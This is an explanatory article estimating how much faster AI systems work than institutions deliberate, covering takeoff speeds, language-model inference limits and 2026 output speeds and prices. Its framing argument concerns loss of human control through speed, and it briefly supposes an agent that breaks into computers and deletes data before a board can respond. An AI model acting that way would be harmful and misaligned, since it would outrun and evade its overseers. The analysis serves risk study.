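# Measuring how much faster AI systems operate than human deliberation

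## The claim and the quantities it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. A recurring argument in the field is that computers run quickly and institutions decide slowly, so an AI system that went wrong might do its damage before a company board, regulator, legislature or cabinet had settled on a response. Put plainly, the claim is that an AI-driven failure would be over within one decision cycle, which is the time from an event to an institution's action on it. A failure is "over" in this sense if nothing the institution does at the end of its cycle would change the outcome much, even if the failure is still running.

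AI Impacts lays out the reasoning in *argument for ai x risk from loss of control through speed* ("x risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society. People need time to make choices that are better than random, and faster change leaves them less time to notice a problem, understand it and correct course. At some pace, human involvement becomes negligible. Similarly, a car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts, which even perfect brakes cannot shorten.

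*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI and lists a controller that is too slow among the causes of lost control. A controller that cannot react in time has to act on predictions, which may be poor when the system is complex and fast.

This problem is different from the more familiar one of law lagging behind technology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. That lag leaves rules outdated, but a legislature could be years behind the technology and still have ample time to deal with any single incident. Even with excellent, current rules, a regulator could miss an incident that lasts one afternoon.

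*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the lag as an inequality, $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$, where $\tau_{\rm AI}$ is the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment and $\tau_{\rm response}$ is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. The inequality does not imply that the gap between capability and control is widening, because the changes may be small, the safety margins wide or the improvements in control effective. The gap widens only if capability grows faster than control, $dC_{\rm AI}/dt > dC_{\rm control}/dt$. Similarly, a single failure that begins and ends within a decision cycle may be trivial or easy to reverse, so its duration alone does not determine how serious it is.

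### Bostrom's three ranges

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks how long it would take to get from a machine about as capable as a person to one vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls this transition the takeoff, sorts takeoffs by how long they last, and describes what people could do during each kind.

A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try one policy after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. That leaves some chance to respond but not enough time to build new political or technical systems, so people would have to use the ones they had. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days and offers, in Bostrom's words, "scant opportunity for humans to deliberate". The outcome then depends on earlier preparations. At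 the slowest end of the fast range, he allows for an act comparable to opening the "nuclear suitcase", but only if it is elementary or somebody planned it in advance.

Bostrom's fast range closely resembles the decision-cycle claim, but it refers to the duration of a rise in capability rather than of a failure. A takeoff lasting years could include a failure that lasts an hour. Bostrom concedes that the fast range has no precedent, since the nearest parallels, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, took at least decades, and the agricultural revolution took centuries to millennia. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable.

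His ranges also leave a gap, because fast ends at days and moderate begins at months, so weeks belong to neither. He offers the durations as examples, not hard boundaries, but a committee that meets every three weeks works on a timescale that falls in the gap. Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the line elsewhere. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A fast takeoff in their sense could leave time for several board meetings.

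Other writers define takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the clock time between two levels of capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts Bostrom's ranges with Christiano's 2018 definition, under which a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would mean extremely rapid growth by historical standards. The definition has no direct bearing on whether a board could meet in time, so anyone who uses "fast" in the decision-cycle claim has to specify a number of hours or days.

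### Speed and number

Bostrom separates a mind that is faster from a group that is larger. His "speed superintelligence" can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, where "much" means something like several orders of magnitude. The example is an emulation, a simulation of a whole human brain on a computer. At 10,000 times human speed it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. His "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Here the example is an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, with our communication technology and a million times our population. (There is a third form, "quality superintelligence", which thinks better as opposed to faster. It affects the clock indirectly, by changing how much work a task takes.)

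Whether speed or numbers helps more depends on the work. Speed suits a long series of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before, while numbers suit work that people can split into pieces and check separately. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would, depending on how much their individual performance varies and whether they find a clever way to complement each other. They also have to spend time communicating. But the same ten people could answer a thousand unrelated letters nearly ten times as fast as one person.

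A phrase like "a thousand days of work per day" could describe one copy running at a thousand times human speed or a thousand copies running at human speed. Only the single fast copy could complete, in one day, a chain of dependent steps that would take a human a thousand days. AI systems can have both advantages, since anyone with enough hardware can run many copies of the same software. Multiplying the speed by the number of copies gives the total rate of work only if the work divides perfectly among them.

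### The terms

The AI systems in question today are mostly large language models, which produce text piece by piece. An AI agent is a large language model that can use other software to carry out tasks with many steps. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word | A 300-word email is about 400 tokens |
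| Output speed | Tokens per second that one running copy of a model produces for one user | A copy that writes the email in 10 seconds has an output speed of 40 tokens per second |
| Throughput | Tokens per second that a machine or fleet produces for all users together | A machine that writes 50 such emails at once, each in 10 seconds, has a throughput of 2,000 tokens per second |
| Wall-clock time | Time as an outside observer's clock measures it | The 50 emails take 10 seconds of wall-clock time, not 500 |
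| Serial speed ratio | How many times faster one AI copy finishes a piece of work than one person does, in wall-clock time | A person finds a software fault in 5 hours and one copy finds it in 30 minutes: the ratio is 10 |
| Parallel copies | Instances of a model running at the same time, on separate or shared work | Twenty copies each review a different contract |
| Action | One step by which an AI agent affects a computer system, such as a command, a file change or a web request | An agent that deletes a file and then sends a web request has taken two actions |
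| Work content | The hours of skilled human work that a given course of events would require | Two specialists working 40 hours each could carry out a certain break-in: the work content is 80 hours |
| Decision cycle | The time from an event to an institution's action on it: noticing, reporting, convening, deciding, acting | A fault occurs on Monday, the board hears of it on Thursday, meets the next Wednesday and has the system shut down that Friday: 11 days |

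People are most likely to confuse output speed with throughput, because both are measured in tokens per second. A company can double its throughput by buying a second machine, but no single email will arrive any sooner. Throughput therefore depends on how many emails are being written at once, while output speed measures how fast each one is written.

Output speed also differs from the serial speed ratio, because a copy that writes quickly can still finish late if it writes ten times more than the job needs or spends most of its time waiting for another program. The ratio also applies only to a model running on particular equipment. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how to compare AI with human cognition, treats response speed as a separate metric because it depends partly on how a system approaches a problem and partly on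 the hardware and the network. The paper compares a system that fixes a coding bug in one minute with a system that takes six hours. If both fixes are equally good, a test that scores only correctness gives the two systems the same mark.

### Why a ratio gives no duration

How long an AI system would take to cause a disaster depends on the work content of the disaster as well as the system's speed. At 100 times human speed, a single copy of the system would need six minutes for a disaster with a work content of 10 hours, and 10 hours for one with a work content of 1,000 hours, which is about half of one person's working year. A disaster with a work content of a million hours, or a year's work for 500 people, would take it nearly fourteen months. A board that meets every three months would miss the first two disasters entirely but would meet at least four times during the third.

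Waiting further limits how much a faster system can shorten the total time. If the 1,000-hour course of events also includes a 30-day wait for a hardware delivery, the total is 30 days and 10 hours. Making the system ten times faster again only reduces this to 30 days and one hour.

Bostrom's own schematic formula has the same limitation. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to his next chapter, restates the formula with the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its parts. Even with measurements, it would give a rate, and calculating a duration would also require stating how much intelligence must increase.

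Much of the dispute over the fast range is about this missing quantity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* dismisses as absurd the idea that AI research could go from clearly sub-human to obviously super-human systems in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not run on such timescales. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues more carefully that the case for a fast takeoff depends on two unstated assumptions, a large intelligence multiplier and a short absolute timescale. According to the paper, where progress needs physical experiments, defenders of a fast takeoff must explain how the experiments could finish so quickly. More intelligence doesn't remove the need for experiments, because the uncertainty that makes intelligence valuable also limits what an agent can work out without testing. The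 paper makes an exception for digital domains, where testing can be fast and there may be no chokepoints, but it caps the multiplier even there.

These objections are stronger against the claim that a takeoff could happen within hours than against the claim that a failure could. A takeoff requires a research programme, while a failure might require only that an agent break into some computers and delete what it finds. That work is digital, feedback on it is quick, and there may not be much of it. Whether a given failure is like that has to be argued case by case.

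Relative speed largely decides the outcome by itself in one setting, a direct contest. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (LLM stands for large language model) describes a robotic hand with a high-speed camera that can win every round of rock-paper-scissors by detecting the opponent's throw as it forms. The hand operates inside the opponent's "OODA loop", a military term for the sequence of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It needs only a slight advantage in each round, not great intelligence. The same is true of a trading program that beats its rivals by a nanosecond. An engineer trying to shut out an intruding agent may well be in a similar contest. A board waiting for its next meeting is in a different position, because its timetable is fixed in days and what matters is whether the failure runs its course within them.

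### The institution's side

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even with superintelligent AI advisers, the speed of human brains and the pace of institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. Its example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on emergency authorization of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its final-stage trial results. The delay was possibly due to the agency's having to announce such meetings at least 15 calendar days ahead, a requirement that faster analysis would not shorten.

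But organizations decide some responses in advance. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies and governments move slowly relative to their members, then describes a shop employee who stops a thief on the spot. The employee can act at once because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. Automatic cut-offs and standing orders work the same way. The decision-cycle claim therefore applies only to responses that nobody has decided on yet. A rule the board adopted last year may still apply to a failure that happens too fast for the board to discuss. Bostrom makes the same point in his remark about earlier preparations.

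To test the claim against a particular failure, one has to state that failure's work content, in hours of skilled human work. The other quantities describe AI systems and institutions in general, and the claim needs an estimate of each:

- how fast one AI system thinks and works, as a serial speed ratio, which is a plain number with no unit (output speed, in tokens per second, is one of the measurements behind it);
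- how many copies run at once, as a count of parallel copies;
- how much they do to the systems around them, in actions per hour, since a copy may think quickly and act seldom;
- how long the institution takes to decide and act, as a decision cycle in hours or days of wall-clock time.

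## What limits the speed at which a language model produces text

A well-known argument for very fast AI compares clock speeds. Neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in a modern AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. By this reasoning, an AI running on the chip should think at least ten million times faster than a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, used the comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. If the argument held, the serial speed ratio would be so large that hardly any institution's timetable could matter.

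Erdil (2024) argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that nothing useful happens in one tick of a processor's clock. Most large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). On the A100, a GPU from 2020, fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A language model's basic operation is matrix multiplication, which combines large grids of numbers. Even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and one big enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model can produce about 50 tokens per second.

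A model could exceed that figure. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same chain would take less than a millisecond, which would allow over 1,000 tokens per second if the operator were willing to leave most of the chip idle. A thousand tokens is about 750 words, and a fast typist types one word a second, so the ratio would be about 750, still far below ten million.

### The replies to Erdil

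Most objections in the comments are that 50 tokens per second is already very fast. One commenter converts this to 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily 100 times what a developer usually writes, but concedes that the models of the day could produce little except boilerplate. Erdil agrees that models write faster than people. He puts the gap at roughly 20 times for text and ten billion times or more for multiplying whole numbers, and he doubts that "thinking speed" is one quantity because these gaps differ so much. Speed also trades off against quality. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, but he would say GPT-4 thinks faster on anything difficult.

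Another commenter proposes comparing speeds only on the harder tasks that both people and models can do, and guesses that models are 10 to 100 times faster there. This is close to the serial speed ratio as defined above, and it seems the most useful version of the question. Erdil would rather compare total arithmetic. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, similar to one H100, the A100's successor. A commenter replies that this number describes the brain's internal workings, and that a process using far less computation might produce the same thoughts. Total arithmetic also has little to do with wall-clock time, which is what matters to a board.

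The clock-speed argument is stronger as a claim about future hardware. One commenter imagines a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in a model the size of GPT-3. By their calculation, this hardware would run about a million times faster than the brain and need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil replies that signals would take too long to cross that much silicon. The commenter proposes dividing the circuits among about 10,000 chips with optical links, but concedes that slower, shared hardware earns more money from the same amount of silicon, so nobody has a commercial reason to build the faster design.

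### One token at a time

Running a trained model to produce text is called inference, and it has two stages. In the first, known as prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can work on them side by side. In the second, known as decoding, the model writes its answer, and here each token depends on every token before it. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses this dependence as a product of probabilities, with one factor for each token. For a text of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, the product is

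$$P(abc)=P(a)\cdot P(b\mid a)\cdot P(c\mid ab)$$

where $P(c\mid ab)$ is the probability of $c$ given that $a$ and $b$ came before it. The model cannot choose $c$ until it has settled $a$ and $b$. An answer twice as long therefore takes about twice as long to write, however many chips are standing by. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

Each decoding step also requires moving a lot of data. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, are usually too large to stay next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. As Patel and Singh (2026) describe in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the chip fetches the weights from memory, uses them once for one token and then fetches them again for the next. It must also re-read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. The 70 billion weights of Llama 3 70B, an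 open model, occupy 140 gigabytes (GB). The cache adds only 1.3 GB after 4,000 tokens but 43 GB after 128,000, so a long conversation slows the model down.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory can deliver data. Dividing it by the size of the weights gives a rough ceiling on steps per second for a single user. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) applies this to a small model with 7 billion weights (14 GB) on an A100 that reads 2,039 GB per second. Each token takes at least 7 milliseconds, which allows about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic circuits could handle around 10,000 tokens per second, so they are idle almost all the time.

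### Splitting a model across chips

If one chip reads too slowly, an operator can divide the weights among many, and each then reads only its share. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, and the exchanges take longer as more chips join. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a simple formula for the time per token, shown here for the case where reading takes longer than arithmetic:

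$$t = 4L\cdot 2\,\mu\text{s}\,(\sqrt{N}-1)+\frac{W}{N\,B}$$

$L$ is the number of layers, each with four exchanges between chips, $N$ the number of chips, $W$ the size of the weights and $B$ the memory bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips makes a single copy of the model faster up to a point, then slower. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and an H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. With 8 chips, the exchanges take 1.2 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 5.3, so the model produces about 155 tokens per second. With 26 chips, the times are 2.6 and 1.6 milliseconds, and the speed reaches its maximum of about 235 tokens per second. With 100 chips, reading the weights takes only 0.4 milliseconds, but the exchanges take 5.8, and the speed falls to about 160 tokens per second.

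*Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of this work by its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, gives two rules of thumb. Output speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. It rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth. Without the fixed delays, operators could quadruple speed every time they doubled the cost per token.

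Researchers disagree about how long the delays must be. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA calculate that 128 chips with conventional memory could run Llama 3.1 405B at about 750 tokens per second for one user. Erdil's more detailed calculation gives a maximum of 122 for the same model on H100s. Their assumptions differ most on how long each exchange takes. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds, based on other fast hardware, and leave out software overhead. Erdil takes a figure of at least 6.8 microseconds from the code of NVIDIA's communication software and adds about 4 for launching each multiplication. His estimate is better for predicting what systems of that time could do, while the higher one is more useful for judging how much engineers could still improve them.

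### Sharing a machine among users

Fetching the weights to produce a single token leaves most of a machine's computing capacity unused, so operators use batching, in which the machine fetches each weight once and applies it to the next token of many users. As the number of users in a batch grows, total throughput at first rises greatly, while each user's text is produced only slightly more slowly.

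Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 500 GB. The machine is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips that together read 576 TB per second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Suppose that $B$ users (the letter no longer means bandwidth) each send an 8,000-token prompt and receive 1,000 tokens. Fetching the weights a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, and each user's cache adds about half a millisecond. The arithmetic takes 1.5 milliseconds per user, mostly for the prompt. Because the rack can do arithmetic for new prompts while it fetches data for old ones, the total is whichever is longer:

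$$t=\max(1.5B,\;869+0.5B)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

The two are equal at 869 users. Up to that number, adding users increases throughput. Beyond it, the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied, so each new user slows the others without increasing throughput.

Real racks fall well short of this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 recorded runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design, and fitted three corrections. The chips achieve about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and communication and scheduling add a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds to every step. The last two columns below apply these corrections, including the delay for each of the 1,000 steps.

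| Users on the rack | Ideal output speed (tokens per second for each user) | Ideal throughput (tokens per second) | Corrected output speed | Corrected throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 127 | 127 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 | 107 | 93,000 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 | 89 | 178,000 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 | 36 | 356,000 |

The top row is somewhat pessimistic, because Kimi uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token and a lone user would not need the rest. Correcting for this would raise the speed only so far, because a step that takes at least 5 milliseconds can happen at most 200 times a second, even if the reading and arithmetic take no time. The 5 milliseconds is a single value fitted across many set-ups, though, and Epoch AI expects the true delay to vary with the model and the chips. The calculation by Davies and colleagues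 suggests that better engineering could shorten it.

The corrected columns also show that faster generation makes each token more expensive. Cutting the number of users from 10,000 to 100 makes each copy about three and a half times faster but reduces the rack's output by a factor of 29. Because the rack costs about the same to run either way, each token becomes roughly 29 times as expensive. Estimates of what a fleet of AI agents could do therefore need to take speed and number of copies from the same row. Multiplying the speed in the 100-user row by 10,000 copies would give about three and a half times the output the rack can produce.

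Operators choose how fast to run a model based on what customers will pay for. Epoch AI notes that 10 tokens per second was enough a few years ago, because a person was reading along. That is now too slow for models that reason at length and agents that work through many steps.

### More than one token per step

The limit of 200 applies to steps, and a step can yield several tokens. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. The large model accepts each guess with a probability that depends on how likely the token was under each model. At the first rejection, it replaces that token with its own choice and discards the guesses after it. This procedure is designed to give any text exactly the same probability as if the large model had written it alone, so quality does not suffer.

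If the large model accepts each guess with probability $\alpha$ and the draft contains $\gamma$ guesses, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

$$V=\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}{1-\alpha}$$

With an acceptance rate of 80%, which he finds typical, four guesses yield about three tokens. Longer drafts help less, since $V$ cannot exceed five at that rate. The draft model also takes time. If a pass of the large model takes 10 milliseconds and each guess takes 1, four guesses and one pass take 14 milliseconds. That is a little under 5 milliseconds per token, so the speed roughly doubles. In his full model, Llama 3.1 405B speeds up by a similar factor, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, while the cost rises only from $6.54 to $7.33 per million tokens.

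According to Epoch AI, the best current versions of speculative decoding triple decoding throughput. At three tokens per step, a limit of 200 steps per second allows about 600 tokens per second. The extra checking uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle, so the technique loses its advantage when the rack's circuits are already busy.

### Memory on the chip

Some companies store the weights on the same chip that does the arithmetic, so they don't have to be fetched from separate memory. This on-chip memory is extremely fast but takes up a lot of space. A Groq chip holds only 230 megabytes but reads them at about 80 TB per second, about 24 times the bandwidth of an H100. According to Patel and Singh, serving a 70-billion-weight model takes around 576 of these chips in nine racks, which deliver about 300 tokens per second to each user. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon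 wafer, which gives it 44 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second. Llama 3 70B at full precision would need four of them.

The gain in speed is much smaller than the gain in bandwidth. Erdil found Groq only two to three times faster than the quickest provider using NVIDIA chips, as the cube-root rule predicts. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* gives a benchmark of 1,500 tokens per second for a Cerebras system. The system's bandwidth alone would allow about 100 times that speed, so something other than reading the weights must take up nearly all the time.

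Operators give up capacity to get this speed. Davies and colleagues calculate that these designs could serve each user 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, but that they are nearly ten times less cost-effective than conventional memory for ordinary service at low speeds. Some customers evidently still want the speed, since OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy over $10 billion worth of Cerebras capacity, partly for models that write long chains of reasoning. Davies and colleagues think that going beyond 10,000 tokens per second will require smaller models, shorter contexts or a less sequential way of writing.

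The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* proposes several ways to speed up generation, including merging layers, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and building the trained weights directly into the circuits. The author guesses that combining them all might cut the time to generate a program from 1.5 seconds to 10 milliseconds. Nobody has built such a system, and several of the steps would probably reduce the quality of the output somewhat.

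### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models start from random noise or blanks and refine every position in the text together over multiple rounds, instead of producing tokens one after another. If there are fewer rounds than tokens, the model makes fewer passes than an autoregressive one would. However, the basic version cannot reuse a key-value cache, and *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) notes that it therefore slows down as texts get longer.

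Maintaining quality is the harder problem. A diffusion model that fills two positions at once picks each token without knowing the other, so if asked to put two names in random order, it could write the same name twice. *ParallelBench* (2025) found severe losses of quality on simple tasks like this, which are trivial for people and autoregressive models. *TiDAR* (2025) points out that diffusion models often produce their best results when they settle one token per round, but this gives up the speed advantage. Diffusion models also gain less from batching. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) found that autoregressive models had higher throughput when serving many requests together.

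Those results are from late 2025, and the gap may have narrowed. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) presents models that can write one token at a time, write in parallel, or draft in parallel and check their own drafts. Its developers report that, in their own tests, these models were faster and more accurate than the leading open models of either type. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) leaves open whether diffusion will make models more intelligent or only faster. Even if it only makes them faster, they can use the extra speed to write longer chains of reasoning or try more solutions in the same time, which improves the answer without producing it sooner.

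## How output speed and price have changed

In the second half of 2026, the standard service for a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) produced roughly 40 to 70 tokens per second. Erdil calculated a speed of about 50 for a typical large model of 2024, so standard output had not become noticeably faster, although the models had become far more capable. Customers who paid extra could get much faster output, and by August 2026 one premium service had reached 750 tokens per second.

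### What companies sell

Developers seldom publish the speed of their standard service, but they do advertise premium services as a multiple of it, so the standard speed can be estimated. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the Ultrafast service for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best model, produces up to 750 tokens per second and runs up to 14 times faster than the standard service. Dividing 750 by 14 gives about 54 tokens per second for the standard service. This estimate is approximate because both numbers are maximums and OpenAI may have measured them under different conditions.

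Er (2026), who works for Cerebras, the supplier of the service's chips, compares the same service with rival models in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, using speeds from an independent testing company. In this comparison, Ultrafast is 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5 times faster than Claude Opus 4.8 in its premium "fast mode". That implies about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for fast Opus 4.8. *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article about the GPT-5.6 launch, also gives about 150 for fast Opus 4.8, and about 100 for the fast mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

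Anthropic introduced fast mode with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, claiming 2.5 times the standard speed. Its documentation, *Fast mode*, describes it as the same model in a faster configuration. The mode speeds up output but doesn't shorten the wait before the first token, so long answers benefit more than short ones. OpenAI followed in March with a mode that made GPT-5.4 run 1.5 times faster. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) links the sudden interest in speed to agents, because delays add up over their many steps.

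OpenAI opened a preview of Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers on 13 August, and on 30 September it announced a second version, for the more capable GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI figures reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务* (2026), the Astra version generates up to 300 tokens per second. That report puts it at up to 8 times the standard speed in Codex and up to 6 times in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. These figures suggest a standard speed between 38 and 50 tokens per second.

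Sol's Ultrafast service runs on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, but Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, writes that Astra's runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the same generation as the chips in Epoch AI's example rack. NVIDIA has an interest in showing that customers don't need a rival's chips, but 300 tokens per second is well within the roughly 600 that speculative decoding would allow on such a rack.

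Smaller models are faster still. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model, in February 2026, and SummarizeMeeting's *Codex Spark* reports that it generates over 1,000 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model in July 2026, at 939 tokens per second, followed by HyperNova 60B at 436. Neither was among the four models it ranked as most intelligent.

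| Date | Model and service | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary service** | | | |
| 2024 | Typical large model | About 50 | Erdil's calculation |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 68 | Derived from Er, a vendor's comparison |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54 | Derived from OpenAI's claims |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 38 to 50 | Derived from OpenAI's claims, via IT之家 |
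| **Premium service** | | | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times standard | Anthropic's claim |
| June 2026 | Codex, fast mode | About 100 | Rough figure in *The Sol Also Rises* |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | Same article, and consistent with Er |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | OpenAI's claim |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Up to 300 | OpenAI's claim, via IT之家 |
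| **Smaller models** | | | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | OpenAI's claim, via SummarizeMeeting |
| July 2026 | Mercury 2 | 939 | Measured by Artificial Analysis |
| July 2026 | HyperNova 60B | 436 | Measured by Artificial Analysis |

Ultrafast speeds up whole tasks less than it speeds up text generation. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks, and Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster from start to end. If text generation really was 14 times faster, it must have taken up about 88% of the original time. In a one-hour task, that would be 53 minutes of writing and 7 minutes of other work, such as running other programs. Ultrafast would cut the writing to about 4 minutes without shortening the other work. Even if writing took no time at all, the task would finish only about nine times faster.

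### Whether the best model is getting faster

OpenAI guarantees minimum speeds for customers of its own fast mode, a cheaper and slower service than Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists these minimums for models from 2024 to 2026. The minimum is 80 tokens per second for GPT-4o, the flagship of May 2024, 50 for GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.5, and 80 again for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures show no sign of steady growth, but they are round numbers chosen for a contract, and the list omits the original GPT-4 of 2023. The list also dates from mid-2026, so it reflects the speeds of old and new models on recent equipment, not their speeds at launch.

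Hardware improved over this period, so developers must have used the gains for something other than speed. Better chips let a developer run a larger model at the same speed, or serve more users at once and charge each of them less. Most developers seem to have chosen larger models and lower costs. Models now also write much more reasoning before they answer, so a user can wait longer for a reply even when the output speed is the same.

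A model can finish a task sooner by writing less, even if it writes no faster. The software company GitLab tested GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks and found that Astra's typical run took 43.4% less time and used 42.7% fewer tokens. These nearly identical reductions suggest that Astra wrote about as fast as Sol but wrote less. Astra also solved fewer of the tasks, 63.3% compared with 76.7% for Sol.

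Premium services jumped from about 150 tokens per second to 750 within a few months, but this was a single step that came from moving a frontier model onto a different kind of chip. The next frontier model to get an Ultrafast service ran at 300 tokens per second. *The Sol Also Rises* speculates that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6 Sol to fit on Cerebras chips, since GPT-5.5 could not run on them, and gave up some intelligence to do it. If so, the 750 figure partly reflects a smaller model. Fitting a growth rate to these two services would make little sense.

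Speed at a fixed level of capability has probably risen. In May 2026 Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it marketed as four times faster than other frontier models. According to Journal du Net, it also beat Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of agents. OpenAI made a similar claim in October about its mid-priced model, GPT-6.1 Terra. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports that the model handles tasks such as filling in forms more than three times faster than the company's flagships.

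This second measure seems more relevant to the decision-cycle claim. A break-in that requires a certain level of skill will go faster once a small, fast model has that skill, even if the best models are no faster than before. Unfortunately, the evidence on this measure is mostly marketing comparisons, which are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

### The price of a given capability

Price determines how many copies of a model someone can run and whether they can afford fast ones. Among models of equal capability, price shows a clearer trend than speed. The usual method is to choose a benchmark score, find the cheapest model available at each date that reaches it, and fit a curve through the prices. If that model costs $20 per million tokens one year and 40 cents the next, the price has fallen by a factor of 50.

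Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a median factor of 50 per year. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that the data run from April 2023 to March 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT summarise Epoch AI's rates as about 10 times a year for low benchmark scores and up to 1,000 times for high ones.

Gundlach and colleagues doubt that price falls of 100 to 1,000 times reflect better technology. A company can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit margin, without making the model cheaper to run, but only until the margin is gone. The recent price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had little to do with running costs. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists an introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, due to rise to $20 on 1 December.

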